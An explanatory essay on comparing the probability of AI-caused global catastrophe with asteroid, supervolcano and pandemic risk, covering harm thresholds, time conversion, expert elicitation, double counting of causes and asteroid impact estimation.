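# Comparing the probability of AI catastrophe with pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes on a common footing

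## What is being compared, and what the numbers rest on

Comparative assessment of catastrophic risk tries to estimate, on a single scale, how likely different hazards are to kill a large part of humanity. The natural hazards compared are usually asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes (volcanoes capable of the largest known eruptions) and pandemics, though a pandemic can also start with an engineered germ. Artificial intelligence (AI) was added more recently. A common threshold for a global catastrophe is the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, which is currently over 800 million people.

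Two published risk figures can be compared directly only if they cover the same period and count the same outcome. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey, gave a 2% probability to an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050. Suppose a reader has also seen 0.05% for asteroids and volcanoes together. The 2% is forty times as large, but this may not mean that AI is forty times as dangerous, because the 0.05% may cover a century rather than 24 years, and may count only extinction, whereas the 2% counts the death of a tenth of humanity. Those mismatches are mostly simple to correct. A harder difference would remain, because the volcano figure is based on ash layers that geologists have dated, and the AI figure is based on the judgment of informed people.

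### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training language models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems act in line with human goals, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes both posts and adds that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. The worry is about later systems that improve themselves.

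Some prominent researchers backed the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that one of them, Paul Christiano, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Other public estimates did not settle the matter. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, estimated 10% to 20% and said in the same interview that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

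Coxon and LeCun ranked hazards in opposite ways, and neither gave a figure for the hazard they used as a comparison.

Critics object to the number itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody has data on extinction by AI, whereas rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in an air crash rest on a century of safety data. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from a senior scientist will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such events. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate would even look like.

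Retellings also change the estimates themselves. Hubinger's post puts the chance of all humans dying within a decade at more than 10%. Maxwell's opening paragraph drops the "more than" and adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in the quoted post. Shendruk quotes the decade correctly but restates it a few lines later as "by 2030". The estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome" in Scribner's article but a 25% chance of human extinction in the Forecasting Research Institute's. A figure cannot be compared with others in a table if its outcome, deadline and conditions change within a few days of publication.

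People will compare AI with other hazards anyway, because they use estimates of its risk to make decisions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI, but began to reconsider after a colleague, Jacob Tsimerman, left mathematical research for AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives a calculation that could justify such a move: if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is just the population multiplied by the reduction in probability, so deciding whether AI deserves the effort more than another hazard requires someone to estimate probabilities for both.

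### Frequency and degree of belief

Shendruk's complaint draws on one of two common meanings of probability. On the frequentist reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over the long run. A fair die shows a six about once in six rolls, and anyone can check this by rolling it many times. On the Bayesian reading, a probability is a person's degree of belief, given the information they have. Someone who would pay at most 10p for a ticket worth £1 if a given horse wins has a degree of belief of about 10% that it will win, even though that race will take place only once.

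Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising beliefs. The odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The theorem does not supply the starting odds, and Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that an assessor with no earlier information has to get them some other way. They also find that the Bayesian interpretation of probability dominates the study of existential risk because estimating frequencies requires a record of past events, though some public health officials still prefer frequencies.

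The contrast with weather forecasting is less sharp than Shendruk makes it. A 30% chance of rain tomorrow is also a degree of belief about an event that happens only once. It is credible because forecasters have issued thousands of such forecasts and could count how often rain followed.

Figures for natural hazards also mix the two. For eruptions the calculation has roughly this form:

probability of catastrophe per century ≈ (very large eruptions expected per century) × (probability that one of them kills more than 10% of humanity)

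The left-hand factor is a frequency. Geologists count and date old eruptions, and if they found one every 20,000 years (a number invented for this example), the factor would be 0.005 per century. No historical record exists for the right-hand factor, because no such eruption has struck a world with modern farming, trade and eight billion people. Using the same eruption rate, an analyst who puts this factor at 10% gets 0.05% per century, while one who puts it at 1% gets 0.005%. Rowe and Beard write that the data can give an objective, if imprecise, rate for the eruption or impact, but that the link between that event and human extinction "must be estimated with some degree of subjectivity".

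Even the rate can be biased, because nobody can observe a past catastrophe that would have left no observers. The record therefore underrepresents the worst events, an effect known as the anthropic shadow.

Estimates of the probability of nuclear war rest partly on history and partly on judgement, which places them somewhere between those for volcanoes and AI. Rowe and Beard describe work by Martin Hellman, who used the historical frequency of nuclear near-misses to help estimate the probability of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962.

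Estimates for AI rest almost entirely on judgement. An estimator has to say how likely it is that somebody builds a system capable of mass killing, that people lose control of it or turn it on others, and that hundreds of millions die as a result. Nobody can count a rate for any of these steps. Smaller harms are recorded, and Shendruk cites a public database of more than 1,600 AI incidents. Harford thinks we might well learn something about large losses from small ones, which people can observe. He may be right, but inferring the death of a tenth of humanity from a fraud or a fatal car accident is a much longer step than inferring a famine from a dated eruption, and it also depends on judgement.

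Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds an even earlier problem in how the risk is defined. A standard formula calculates risk by multiplying hazard (the probability of the harmful event), exposure (the value of what lies in its way) and vulnerability (how badly that suffers). All three terms have a clear meaning for a volcano. In the claim about AI, the exposure is everybody, but Benthall cannot find the hazard, because "AI" does not name an event. This is a fair criticism of Hubinger's post, which did not spell out how AI would wipe people out, according to the BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Better definitions can meet this criticism, though, and researchers have started on the problem. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems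 in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to set out what rigorous quantitative modelling of AI risk would require, and produced an agenda of open questions.

### Turning beliefs into numbers that others can check

If an estimate rests mostly on belief, it matters how the analyst collects that belief. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting experts to state their uncertainty as numbers. For example, a couple planning an outdoor wedding would be running a small elicitation if they put the same written questions about the weather to three neighbours separately, but not if they just chatted with them about it.

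The target question is the one the panel was set up to answer, and its answer is not available. The couple's target question is whether it will rain on the afternoon of the wedding. A calibration question comes from the same field, but the analyst knows the answer or soon will, and can use it to score the experts. The couple might ask each neighbour how many days it rained in the village last June, and then look it up.

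Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it rains on about three in ten of the days for which a forecaster says "30%", that forecaster is calibrated at 30%. Pooling combines several experts' probabilities into one. If three experts say 10%, 20% and 60%, the pooled probability is 30% using the mean or 20% using the median.

Experts need to be scored on how much their answers narrow things down, as well as on calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose rain falls in a town on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. A second forecaster, who says "90%" on 50 days, 45 of them wet, and "10%" on the other 150, 15 of them wet, is also perfectly calibrated and much more useful. The same problem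 arises with ranges. An expert asked for 90% ranges for the heights of ten mountains can answer "between 0 and 10,000 metres" nine times and "between 1 and 2 metres" once. Nine of the ten ranges contain the true height, as 90% ranges should, but the listener learns nothing about the mountains.

Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored in time, so forecasters have to be judged on calibration questions instead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls that tactic "not wholly satisfactory" for human extinction. Even humanity's survival would be weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views, one that puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% and one that puts it at 0.05%. If humanity survives the decade, their credence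 in the 10% view should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

### Ord's table

The philosopher Toby Ord published one of the best-known cross-hazard lists in *The Precipice* (2020). The table in the book covers the next 100 years. These are five of its rows:

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
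| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Ord's total for all hazards, including some not in these rows, is 1 in 6, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Every entry is one author's judgement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers are neither objective nor precise and that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". It also raises the concern that readers may anchor on the numbers too strongly, which Ord does not mention explicitly.

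On those terms, the list is still informative. If every entry were wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, AI could be as low as 1% and supervolcanoes as high as 0.1%, and AI would still rank higher. AI and engineered pandemics could easily change places. Rowe and Beard distinguish using a probability to predict, which requires accuracy, from using it to set priorities, which requires only the right order. Ord's list is plainly better suited to setting priorities. But nothing in the table supports the assumption that Ord's AI estimate is within a factor of ten, and the estimates Scribner collected are enough to make that assumption look optimistic.

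A common footing requires, among other things, a single definition of the outcome. Ord's outcome is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent loss of control. An eruption that starved a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would not count. If the outcome were instead the death of more than 10% of people, the figure for volcanoes would have to rise, perhaps by a lot, while the figure for AI could rise or fall, since a permanent loss of control might kill few people. The 1,000 to 1 ratio between the AI and volcano rows therefore applies only to Ord's definition.

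Probabilities must also cover the same period to be comparable. Rowe and Beard give, as an example of a quantified estimate, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an extinction-level asteroid impact. Over a century that comes to 1 in 100,000, ten times Ord's figure for asteroids and comets. Multiplying by 100 is reasonable for asteroids, whose impact rate hardly changes from year to year, but dividing Ord's 10% for AI by ten does not give a valid estimate of the risk for the coming decade. The estimates in the table also all come from one person, with no ranges and no score on questions whose answers are known, so a reader cannot tell which are well founded and which are guesses.

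To put these risks on a common footing, the analyst first fixes the outcome, the period and the background assumptions, since no two figures are comparable before that. Next, the analyst estimates the natural hazards, because those estimates have the most evidence behind them and show how small the numbers on the scale can get. The analyst then convenes a panel of experts, words the questions so that people can handle very small probabilities, scores the experts on calibration questions and pools their answers. Finally, the analyst tests whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices at each of those steps, and whether the AI figures are too unreliable to rank at all, as the critics of September 2026 hold.

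## Fixing one outcome, one period and one set of assumptions

The analyst has to choose a threshold of harm, a time window, a rule for what counts as the cause and an assumption about prevention, and then apply them to every hazard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly requires anyone who states a probability of AI catastrophe to specify the event, the setting in which people deploy the system, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number.

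Some analysts doubt that matching definitions are enough. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but declined to compare the six mainly by probability. They argued that the hazards arise from such different processes, and the evidence is so uneven, that doing so "would submerge more information than it would reveal". This is a good argument against listing percentages alone, but a weaker one against a table that also states its assumptions.

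### Thresholds of harm

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 forecasters. It used the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe and defined extinction as a population below 5,000. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had experts rate 24 AI risks on a scale whose top level starts at 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a much lower bar, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

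| Threshold | Deaths needed | Did COVID-19 pass it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | All but 0.00006% of humanity | No |
| More than 10% dead within five years | Over 800 million | No |
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 1 million, or none if the losses are large enough | Yes |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | 50, or none if the losses are large enough | Yes |

Official counts put COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, and estimates from excess mortality are two to four times as high. Even 28 million deaths would be only about 0.35% of humanity. Pandemics that kill at least a million people occur several times a century, since the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 also reached that threshold. None of these pandemics killed a tenth of humanity, so an analyst who sets the threshold there has to extrapolate from smaller outbreaks or use the plagues of earlier centuries.

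The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. The XPT's superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). In the same tournament, they thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%), according to Hadshar's write-up of the AI forecasts.

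Financial damage alone can be enough to meet some thresholds, however few people die. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would meet both of the lower thresholds in the table. Hurricane Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 but did over $100 billion of damage, would count as a catastrophe on Saeri and colleagues' scale. They acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

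Some definitions of catastrophe don't require deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) compares asteroid impacts with everyday dangers and lists the people affected separately from the people killed. Ordinary flu kills about 470,000 people a year but makes about a billion ill, or 12% of humanity, so it could count as a global catastrophe every year under the 10% threshold.

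Even a count of deaths needs a baseline. Willis and colleagues discuss a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so the definition must be meant for sudden, new events. The 10% threshold has a milder version of this problem. About 60 million people die in a normal year, so between 3% and 4% of those alive at the start of any five-year period die before it ends. An analyst should say whether the 10% includes these deaths, because if it does, a disaster would need to kill only about another 6%.

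### Exceedance curves

An exceedance curve avoids the need to pick one threshold by showing, for each number of deaths, the yearly probability of an event that kills at least that many people. The curve never rises as the number of deaths increases, because any event that kills a billion people also kills a million. Choosing a threshold means reading the curve at a single point. If the curves for two hazards cross, which hazard ranks higher depends on the threshold. The XPT forecasts imply that the curves for nuclear war and AI cross somewhere between the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of nearly everyone.

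Much of the work is already done for asteroids. Willis and colleagues estimate that an object about 30 metres across, which could devastate a city, hits roughly every 100 years; one of 300 metres, which could devastate a country, every 100,000 years; and one of 3 kilometres, which could devastate the world, every 10 million years. Those figures give a curve of frequency against object size. Turning it into a curve of frequency against deaths still requires an estimate of how many people an impact of each size would kill.

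The area under an exceedance curve is the average number of deaths per year, which lets an analyst compare hazards without choosing a threshold. But most of that area can come from events that kill billions, for which there is the least evidence.

For AI, the XPT gives probabilities at only two thresholds. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), Vasco Grilo asked the organisers to add several more between them. The XPT's extinction threshold, a reduction of humanity to 5,000 people, means the death of 99.99994% of the population. Grilo guesses that many forecasters who give a probability of extinction are thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%, which are probably much more likely. If so, the XPT's extinction probabilities are too high for the question that the organisers asked.

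A curve for deaths also leaves out disasters that kill few people. For this reason, Willis and colleagues assess damage to ecosystems, social stability and human capabilities as well as mortality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a case that matters particularly for AI, in which gradual changes in institutions cause people to permanently lose meaningful control over their future without any catastrophe. An analyst who cares about that outcome has to estimate it separately, and cannot expect to find a comparable figure for asteroids.

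### From a yearly rate to a longer period

Natural-hazard estimates often come as yearly rates, and AI estimates as probabilities by some date. Let r be the probability of an event in one year. The probability that the year passes without one is 1 − r. If r stays the same and the years are independent, the probability of T years without an event is (1 − r)^T, so the probability of at least one is:

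P = 1 − (1 − r)^T

For rare events, P is very close to r × T, but the two differ more at higher rates. Williams, who wrote up the XPT's forecasts on biological risk, reports that teams most often started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year for a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the formula gives the roughly 20% to 24% that several teams cited, while r × T would give 23% to 27%.

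The formula suits asteroids because their impact rate is steady and a year without an impact makes one next year neither more nor less likely. (Once astronomers know an object's orbit, they can replace the long-run rate with a calculation for that object.)

Assuming a constant yearly risk fails for AI because the risk in a given year depends on what AI systems can do by then, how widely people use them and how well people control them. The XPT superforecasters' median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. These medians imply a risk of about 0.001% a year until the end of 2030, then 0.036% a year until 2050 and 0.028% a year after that. Extending the pre-2030 rate to the end of the century would give about 0.1%, less than a twentieth of the 2.13% they forecast. The implied yearly rate for natural causes only about doubles over the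 whole period.

The error can also run the other way. If Hubinger's 10% within a decade were a constant rate, it would imply a 54% chance of extinction by 2100. Hubinger did not say that, and someone who thinks the next ten years are the most dangerous would reject it.

When the yearly risk varies, the calculation needs a separate r for each year:

P = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_T)

Nobody can supply 74 separate rates for AI, but a panel can give probabilities for several dates, as the XPT's did, and for different speeds of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did both in 2026. Its median expert put the risk of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The forecast risk is therefore about twelve times as high under rapid progress by 2030 but five times as high by 2100, so no single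 multiplier converts one scenario's figures into the other's.

Uncertainty about the rate causes a further problem, even if the rate is constant. Imagine an expert who thinks it equally likely that a technology carries a 2% yearly risk or none at all. Putting the average of 1% a year into the formula gives 63% over a century. The correct answer is half of the 87% that a 2% rate would produce, or about 43%. The gap is negligible for the tiny rates of asteroids, but it can be large for AI, where some experts think the danger is serious and others think it is close to zero.

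### The event and the deaths that follow

Rates usually measure how often events such as eruptions occur, but the threshold is defined by deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates the hazard (a potential source of harm) from the event and its consequences. The earlier two-factor calculation for eruptions makes the same distinction, and it can now cover a definite period.

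A super-eruption produces at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of volcanic deposits. If one occurs every 17,000 years on average, the probability of at least one in the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is 1 − (1 − 1/17,000)^74, or about 0.43%. If there is a 10% chance that such an eruption kills a tenth of humanity, the probability of such a catastrophe in that period is about 0.04%.

The 10% is only an illustration, and it affects the result far more than the eruption rate does. Using Willis and colleagues' rate of one super-eruption per 15,000 years would raise the result to 0.05%, whereas changing the 10% to 50% would raise it to 0.2%. An analyst who compares 0.43% for super-eruptions with 2% for an AI-caused global catastrophe makes a basic mistake, because the 0.43% includes all the eruptions that most of humanity would survive.

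Smaller eruptions may matter too. Willis and colleagues say that eruptions one step down the volcanic explosivity index, on which each step is a tenfold increase in size, happen once or twice every 1,000 years. The chance of at least one by 2100 is therefore 7% to 14%. If only one in 200 of them killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 would be roughly 0.04% to 0.07%, which is about the same as the chance from super-eruptions or higher. A full estimate has to add up the risk from eruptions of every size.

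Splitting an AI estimate in the same way is harder because people disagree about what the event is. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* divides catastrophes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, by whether people lose control of the AI and whether humanity could recover. It estimates a probability of 9.1% for loss-of-control catastrophes and 16.9% for those that arise in other ways. About 63% of the probability in the loss-of-control group is for unrecoverable outcomes, compared with 36% in the other group. All of these figures are judgements, but the split lets a critic say which part seems wrong.

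The XPT forecasts allow a similar comparison across hazards. Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by their median probability of a global catastrophe gives about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. They apparently thought that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, was about ten times as likely to cause human extinction as a nuclear one. The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed. It would be better to ask forecasters directly how bad a catastrophe would be if it happened, as the forecasting site Metaculus does in a series of questions. A page there by Tamay shows a 65% forecast that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95%.

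### Overlapping causes

If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus that killed a billion people, it would be unclear whether to count the catastrophe under engineered pandemics or under AI. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly fits two of their 24 categories.

The XPT could have counted some scenarios twice and left others out. Forecasters listed bioweapons and nuclear war among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons also had their own questions. Narrower questions covered laboratory leaks and bioweapons used by states and by non-state groups. Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of a pathogen released by an AI, which might fit none of these narrower questions.

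An analyst can prevent this by choosing a rule before the panel starts. The simplest is to assign each catastrophe to its nearest cause, the thing that physically kills people, so the terrorists' virus counts as a pandemic. Another is to list the catastrophe under every cause that was necessary for it. A third is to split it between its causes. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 1.0% for an engineered pandemic without AI's help, 0.6% for one that needed AI, and 1.4% for an AI catastrophe without a pathogen. If no two of these can happen together, the true total is 3.0%.

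| Rule | Engineered pandemics | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cause | 1.6% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Every necessary cause | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Equal split | 1.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| No rule, and each panel leaves it to the other | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

Pandemics rank first under the nearest-cause rule, and AI ranks first in every other row. Listing every necessary cause helps show how much safer the world would be if a hazard disappeared, but the rows then add up to more than the total risk. Splitting preserves the total, but the shares are arbitrary. The XPT used fractions differently, to express uncertainty about where an outbreak began. If experts thought there was a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, it counted as 0.3 laboratory leaks. Further investigation could in principle settle an outbreak's origin, but it could not show that AI was responsible for exactly half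 of a pandemic that also needed terrorists and a virus.

The overlap may be large. The AGI estimates above total 26.0%, and a table that counted only loss of control would include about a third of that. Some experts on the institute's 2026 panel argued that AI is becoming so involved in other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial separate risks. Willis and colleagues say AI amplifies the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It is probably safest to estimate the overlap separately, as in the invented example, so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their decision.

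### Assumptions about prevention

A forecast can assume that nobody does anything to prevent the catastrophe, that today's precautions stay the same, or that people respond as the forecaster expects. The XPT asked for the last kind, which Williams calls all-things-considered estimates. She considers this a limitation because forecasters had to guess which policies governments would adopt.

Such a forecast is an average over possible policies. An expert might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% with strong safeguards and 6% without them, and think strong safeguards are 80% likely. The overall forecast would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. A colleague who agrees about both risks but thinks strong safeguards are only 30% likely would forecast 4.5%. Nobody could tell from these two forecasts that the experts disagree only about how likely the safeguards are. Morris therefore recommends asking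 how likely an outcome is if society follows a particular policy.

Saeri and colleagues took this approach. In their business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments continue existing practices but add no new AI-specific measures. In another scenario, they adopt pragmatic mitigations. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With the mitigations, they put it above 10% for five. Some forecasters on the institute's 2026 panel expected governments to prevent AI from killing a tenth of humanity even without a plan, because smaller disasters would push them to act in time.

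Rates from the natural record usually exclude prevention, because no one in the past could deflect an asteroid and no one can yet stop an eruption. Historical pandemic rates cover centuries without vaccines or antibiotics, and most XPT forecasters gave lower figures, partly because of modern medicine. Comparing an unadjusted natural rate with an all-things-considered AI forecast makes AI look relatively safer than it should, because only the AI forecast accounts for future efforts to reduce the risk. An analyst can correct this by estimating how much deflection, food stocks and vaccines would lower the natural rates, or by asking forecasters to estimate AI risk with only today's safeguards.

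## How asteroid, supervolcano and pandemic probabilities are estimated

Researchers estimate the yearly rate of each natural hazard by counting objects or past events. The counts are best for asteroids, because astronomers can find them before they hit Earth. They are worse for eruptions, because the traces disappear with age. Pandemic records go back centuries, but medicine, travel and farming have changed so much that old rates may no longer apply. Estimates of deaths depend heavily on judgement for all three hazards.

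### Asteroids

Survey telescopes find asteroids by photographing the sky repeatedly and detecting points of light that move against the stars. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 38,893 discoveries. These include 874 asteroids more than 1 kilometre across, with about 50 left to find, and 11,373 more than 140 metres across, with about 14,000 left to find. Surveys have therefore found roughly 95% of the asteroids over 1 kilometre but only about 45% of those over 140 metres.

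The number of asteroids still to be found has to be estimated, which is difficult because a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. A survey that catches everything above a certain brightness therefore misses a disproportionate share of dark asteroids. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the near-Earth population by David Nesvorný and colleagues, includes an example in which dark asteroids make up 25% of the population at a given size but only 2.5% of what such a survey finds. *NEOMOD 3* corrects for this with data from an infrared telescope, which detects an asteroid's heat and so gives a better idea of its size. It estimates that there are 830 asteroids over 1 kilometre, give or take 60, and 20,000 over 140 metres, give or take 2,000. NASA's figures imply about 25,000 over 140 metres, which is about a quarter more, a small difference compared with others in this subject.

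Astronomers then calculate from the orbits how likely each asteroid is to hit Earth. For one about a kilometre across, the chance is roughly 1 in 500 million per year. With 830 such asteroids, that means one impact about every 640,000 years. *NEOMOD 3* estimates the interval at about 20,000 years for asteroids over 140 metres and 33 million years for those over 5 kilometres.

Other methods give similar answers. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* simulated the paths of 5 million asteroids over 150 years, and three of them hit Earth. Scaled to the real population, that is one impact by an asteroid larger than 140 metres every 11,000 years. Four hits would have given an interval of about 8,000 years, and two hits about 17,000. All but one of the estimates the paper lists, which date back to 1941, lie between one impact every 10,000 years and one every 100,000. An estimate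 from 1958 is close to one from 2024, although surveys found thousands of asteroids between those years. The undiscovered asteroids therefore probably have much the same orbits as the known ones.

Finding an asteroid also reduces the risk, provided its orbit misses Earth. No known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting, so the remaining risk comes from undiscovered ones. If only 5% of the asteroids over 1 kilometre are still undiscovered, the yearly probability of an impact falls from 1 in 640,000 to about 1 in 12 million, and the probability over the 74 years to the end of 2100 falls from 0.012% to 0.0006%. Comets on very long orbits, which appear with little warning, add some risk to these figures.

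### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers calculate an asteroid's orbit from a series of measured positions. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit Earth, weighted by how well each one fits.

A survey telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. Monitoring centres soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the impact probability passed 1% in late January 2025 and peaked at about 3%. As the asteroid faded, astronomers needed increasingly large telescopes to see it, and their observations in the second half of February ruled out an impact with Earth. EarthSky records a probability of 0.005% as the estimate fell towards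 zero.

The probability rose at first because the range of possible positions was shrinking while Earth was still inside it, so Earth took up a growing share of the range. The probability fell sharply once the range had shrunk enough to exclude Earth.

The asteroid still had a chance of hitting the Moon, which Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) puts at 4.3%. Astronomers describe where the asteroid will pass in 2032 with a coordinate in kilometres. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate in 2025 as −269,000, with a standard error of 23,000. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true value lay between −260,500 and −257,870. A normal distribution with that centre and standard error gives a probability of about 4.2% for this range, close to the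 published figure. If new data had halved the error without moving the centre, the probability would have risen to about 6.3%.

In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed asteroid 2024 YR4, which was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. The estimate moved to −280,610, with a standard error of 720. The Moon was 28 standard errors from that estimate, so the probability of an impact was effectively zero. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

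The original 3% was not a mistake. If astronomers tracked a hundred asteroids that each reached 3%, about three should hit. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can also revise their estimates as they learn more, but they have no equivalent of the orbit calculation for working out how much a given observation should change the estimate.

### Deaths from an impact

An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 could destroy a city, so the harm it does depends on where it lands. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that an asteroid kills more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They assumed that an object like the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908 arrives every 300 years and has a 0.3% chance of hitting a sufficiently urban area. That gives 0.01% per decade. Asteroids of about 100 metres, some of which people might deflect, add another 0.01%. This estimate needs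 only modest judgement, because the frequencies come from data and anyone can look up how much of Earth is urban.

Estimating the risk of impacts that could kill a tenth of humanity takes much more judgement, because most of the victims would die from failed harvests. NASA's slides for a practice exercise (2026) describe a risk model that runs through millions of possible impacts and estimates the damage from blast, heat and tsunamis. In the version described in *Asteroid Impact Risk* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues), global effects begin at 40 gigatons of impact energy, wherever the asteroid lands. That is roughly the energy of an asteroid a little under 1 kilometre across.

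Climate simulations cast doubt on such a sharp threshold. BBC Science Focus' *Asteroid on Earth collision course could spark global winter, warn experts* describes a simulation of an impact by Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres across that would strike with only a few per cent of that energy. If the impact threw 400 million tons of dust into the air, Earth could cool by 4°C and rainfall could drop by 15%. Scientists still disagree even about the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The simulations in *Causes and climatic consequences of the impact winter at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* suggest that dust, sulphur and soot would each have caused severe cooling, but only soot from burning forests could have made it too dark for photosynthesis for many months.

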